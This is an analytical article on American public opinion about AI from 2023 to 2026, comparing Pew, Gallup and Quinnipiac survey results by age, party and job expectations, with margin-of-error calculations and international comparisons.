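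Only an experiment can show that news changes opinion, because random assignment removes the other differences between people who read alarming stories and people who don't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's survival, others read about its present-day harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

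The headlines about survival raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on worries about immediate harms, such as bias and job losses, was inconsistent. So alarming news can make people think AI is more dangerous, at least in one respect. But these participants had lived through 2023, and they answered questions about particular risks instead of weighing concern against excitement. Months of real coverage might have a much larger effect than five headlines, or each story's effect might fade before the next one appears.

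## How opinion has moved since 2023

Concern about AI has stayed at about the level it reached in August 2023. Pew's trend has three later readings, and in each of them between 50% and 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
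| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of Americans who felt more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in August 2023, then by only another point, to 9%, by 2026.

Chance could account for every change in the concerned share since then. The 1-point dip in 2024 is smaller than the 2023 wave's own margin of error, 1.4 points. The margin was 1.6 points in June 2025, according to Mahoning Matters, and 1.8 points in June 2026, when Pew used a smaller sample. The 2-point rise between those two surveys therefore has a margin of

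√(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points.

The margin of error for the comparison between 2023 and 2026 is about 2.3 points. Concern in June 2026 was probably within 2 or 3 points of its August 2023 level.

Pew changed some of its methods over this period. Until June 2024 all panel members answered online, and since then Pew has interviewed some of them by telephone. According to Pew Research Center, 126 of the 3,488 respondents in June 2026, or under 4%, answered by phone. Even if the phone interviews had shifted those respondents' results by 25 points, the total would have moved by only about 1 point, before weighting. For that survey Pew also invited a sample of 4,069 members instead of the whole panel, and it now weights on turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election.

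Pew has not changed the wording of the question or its answers since December 2022, but the introduction may have changed. Pew's 2026 topline omits the definition of AI and the awareness question that came before this question in 2022 and 2023, though Pew may still have used both in the survey. A different introduction could shift the result by a few points, but to produce 52% again it would have had to offset a real change in opinion almost exactly.

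### Young adults and people aged 50 to 64

The flat total hides large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park report the share of each age group who felt more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

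In 2023, adults under 30 were 17 points less likely to be mostly concerned than people aged 50 to 64, but by 2026 they were 8 points more likely.

Pew does not publish margins of error by age for the 2026 survey, but they can be roughly estimated from earlier ones. In December 2022 the margins were 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 2.5 points for those aged 50 to 64. Scaling these up in line with the full sample's margin, which grew from 1.4 to 1.8 points, gives about 5.5 and 3.2 points. If the August 2023 margins matched those of December 2022, the changes since 2023 have margins of about 7 points for adults under 30 and 4 points for those aged 50 to 64. The changes in both groups are well outside these margins, while those in the other two age groups could easily be noise.

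The two large shifts cancel out. Adults under 30 make up about 20% of the adult population, those aged 30 to 49 about 33%, those aged 50 to 64 about 24%, and older people about 23%. Multiplying each group's change by its size gives

0.20 × 13 + 0.33 × 3 − 0.24 × 12 − 0.23 × 2 ≈ 0.3 points,

which is close to the zero change that Pew found.

Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, but the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%. The remainder, nearly all of whom felt both equally, grew from 34% to 45%. Among young adults, concern rose as the more excited share fell from 17% to 11% and the remainder fell from 41% to 34%. Young adults' excitement had hardly dropped during the original rise in concern.

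Some people moved into a new age group between the surveys, but this accounts for little of the change. Three years is a fifth of the 50-to-64 band. The people who turned 50 came from a group in which 48% were mostly concerned in 2023, against 59% in the band they joined, which would lower the older group's figure by about 2 of the 12 points. Among adults under 30, three years replaces about a quarter of the group. If those who were under 30 in both surveys had stayed at 42%, the newcomers aged 18 to 20 would have needed a concerned share of

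(55 − 0.75 × 42) ÷ 0.25 = 94%.

That is not believable, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

On healthcare, too, the June 2026 survey found little change overall but the same split by age. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 37% of adults expected using AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health and 36% expected it to worsen it, much the same as in 2022. But the share of adults under 30 who expected worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of people 65 and over who expected better health rose 8 points, to 42%. Hispanic and Black adults also became more pessimistic, by 11 and 12 points respectively. General concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2026, so the public seems to have become more worried about AI in daily life but not, overall, more pessimistic about its effect on patients.

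### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mostly concerned about AI, the reverse of 2023. In August 2023 about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were mostly concerned. By June 2025, as Anderson and Bishop reported, Republicans had fallen 9 points to 50% and Democrats had risen 5 points to 51%. A year later the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats, according to Roser (2026) in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an Our World in Data article that compares five surveys.

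Pew Research Center puts the 2026 margins of error at 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats, so the margin on the 7-point gap between the parties is about 3.8 points. The 2023 sample was three times as large, so its party margins were probably smaller, and the margin on each party's 10-point change since 2023 is no more than about 4 points. The 1-point Republican drop since June 2025 could be noise, but the 5-point Democratic rise over the same period probably is not.

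A likely reason is that a Republican, Donald Trump, became president in January 2025, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a reversal on a similar question, with Democrats now more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. But Pew's question about concern does not mention the government, and Democratic concern rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023 under a Democratic president. Pew could test this explanation with the party breakdown of its August 2024 survey, run before the election. If Republican concern had already dropped by then, the change of president cannot be the whole reason.

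Party does not explain the age shifts, although young adults lean Democratic. Concern rose 13 points among adults under 30, more than the 10-point rise among Democrats. It fell 12 points among adults aged 50 to 64, more than the 10-point drop among Republicans, even though the 50-to-64 group includes many Democrats, whose concern was probably rising.

### Job expectations

The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while the shares who expected little difference or weren't sure both fell. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only 1 point in that time.

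Among young adults, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs also rose, from 69% to 72%, but the share more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. Evidently, people can expect AI to eliminate jobs and still become less worried about it overall, perhaps because they don't expect to lose their own.

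Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) attributes the decline to alarming headlines and predictions of mass job losses, and adds that research finds such losses are much rarer than people think. It also says that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may explain weak hiring of young office workers. Someone who can't find a first job may well blame AI whether or not it is the cause. Pew's figures cannot separate the effect of headlines from that of a hard job search, and older people see many of the same headlines.

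### Why Gallup and Quinnipiac found a rise

Two other pollsters found that opinion of AI became more negative in the year to spring 2026. Gallup and Bentley University ask each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's telephone poll (2026) asks whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in respondents' day-to-day lives. The "more harm" share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

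Gallup's earlier results reduce the apparent conflict with Pew. Gallup's "more harm" share was 40% in 2023 and only 1 point lower three years later, while Pew's concerned share ended where it began. The two polls differed in between, when Gallup's share fell by 9 points and Pew's by only 2.

They also agree closely about young adults. The table compares the two measures for people aged 18 to 29:

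| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 47% |

Both series fall 3 points in 2024 and then rise steeply. Gallup uses its own panel and asks a different question, so the similar pattern is good evidence that the change among young adults is real and not a quirk of Pew's panel.

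The disagreement between Gallup and Pew must therefore come mainly from older people. Gallup found that negative views grew in every age group between 2025 and 2026, with the largest increase among young people. Pew found that concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 over the same year, which held down its overall figure.

Differences in the questions may explain part of this. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask people to judge what AI does or will do, whereas Pew asks how its growing use makes them feel. People could come to see AI as more harmful without feeling more anxious, especially if they had grown used to it. In Pew's own surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose 7 points while general concern barely moved, which fits this explanation. Gottfried and colleagues also found that the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%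 in February 2026.

Whether a poll offers a middle answer is a weaker explanation. Roser points out that many people choose one when it is offered, as 37% did in Pew's 2026 survey. This helps explain why a larger share chose "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll, which has no middle answer, than in Gallup's, where 52% chose "equal". It doesn't explain why Gallup's figure moved and Pew's did not, because both polls offer a middle answer.

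Quinnipiac's rise partly reflects fewer undecided people. The share who did not know or did not answer fell from 18% to 11%, and the "more good" share fell from 38% to 34%. Among people who picked a side, "more harm" rose from

44 ÷ 82 ≈ 54% to 55 ÷ 89 ≈ 62%,

a change of 8 points instead of 11. The question gives no 2023 reading, so it cannot show whether the rise was a return to an earlier level, as Gallup's was. Quinnipiac did ask employed people in all three years whether they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. That is a small dip followed by a larger rise, and it ends above the 2023 level.

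All three pollsters found growing pessimism about jobs in general. The share of Gallup respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in about the same period.

More Americans are negative than positive about AI in every survey Roser compares. Roser included only surveys with random samples, not polls that anyone can sign up for. Strong opinions also lean negative. In an October 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% from an AP-NORC poll published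 in October.

Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That reading goes a little too far, because the question itself raised the possibility and 35% of respondents were only "somewhat" concerned.

### Awareness and chatbot use

The years since 2023 provide another test of whether growing awareness of AI raises concern. If it generally does, concern should have kept rising as more people became familiar with AI.

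Americans have become more familiar with AI. Gallup found that 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026. Use of any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, when 24% of adults used one every day. Before 2026, Pew asked these questions only of people who had heard of the tools. The change is unlikely to explain increases this large, because ChatGPT use had already nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025 under the old wording.

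Meanwhile, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited was 52% at both the start and the end of the period. This counts against a simple version of the awareness explanation, in which people become more concerned as they hear more about AI. The results by age also count against it. Gallup found that familiarity had increased in every age group, but in Pew's data concern rose sharply among the young and fell among people aged 50 to 64.

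A narrower version of the claim could still be true. The first wave of news about chatbots may have alarmed people in a way that later news did not, or later good and bad impressions may have offset each other. Opinion can also sour without people feeling better informed. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, while the share expecting more harm rose 11 points.

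Evidence from abroad also suggests that awareness and worry need not go together. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew survey of 25 countries, found that in many of them people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. Enthusiasts may follow the subject more closely, so this does not show that hearing more about AI reduces worry.

Young Americans use AI heavily but are increasingly uneasy about it. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. But 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. McClain and Park add that young adults are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

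This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding by Palm and colleagues that users of AI tools worried slightly less than other people. Both can be true if users are less worried than nonusers of the same age, but young people in both groups have become more worried. Pew's June 2026 sample included 1,919 chatbot users and 1,568 nonusers, enough to compare the two within age groups.

### The United States and other countries

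Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries Pew surveys. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% in the United States, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

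The gap is wider on jobs. Among Americans, 71% expected AI to reduce employment, compared with a median of 46%. Only South Korea and Australia, both at 76%, were more pessimistic. Yet in Pew Research Center's 2025 report, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share of the 25 countries. The two Korean figures come from different years, but such a large difference suggests that many South Koreans expect AI to cut jobs without being mainly worried about it.
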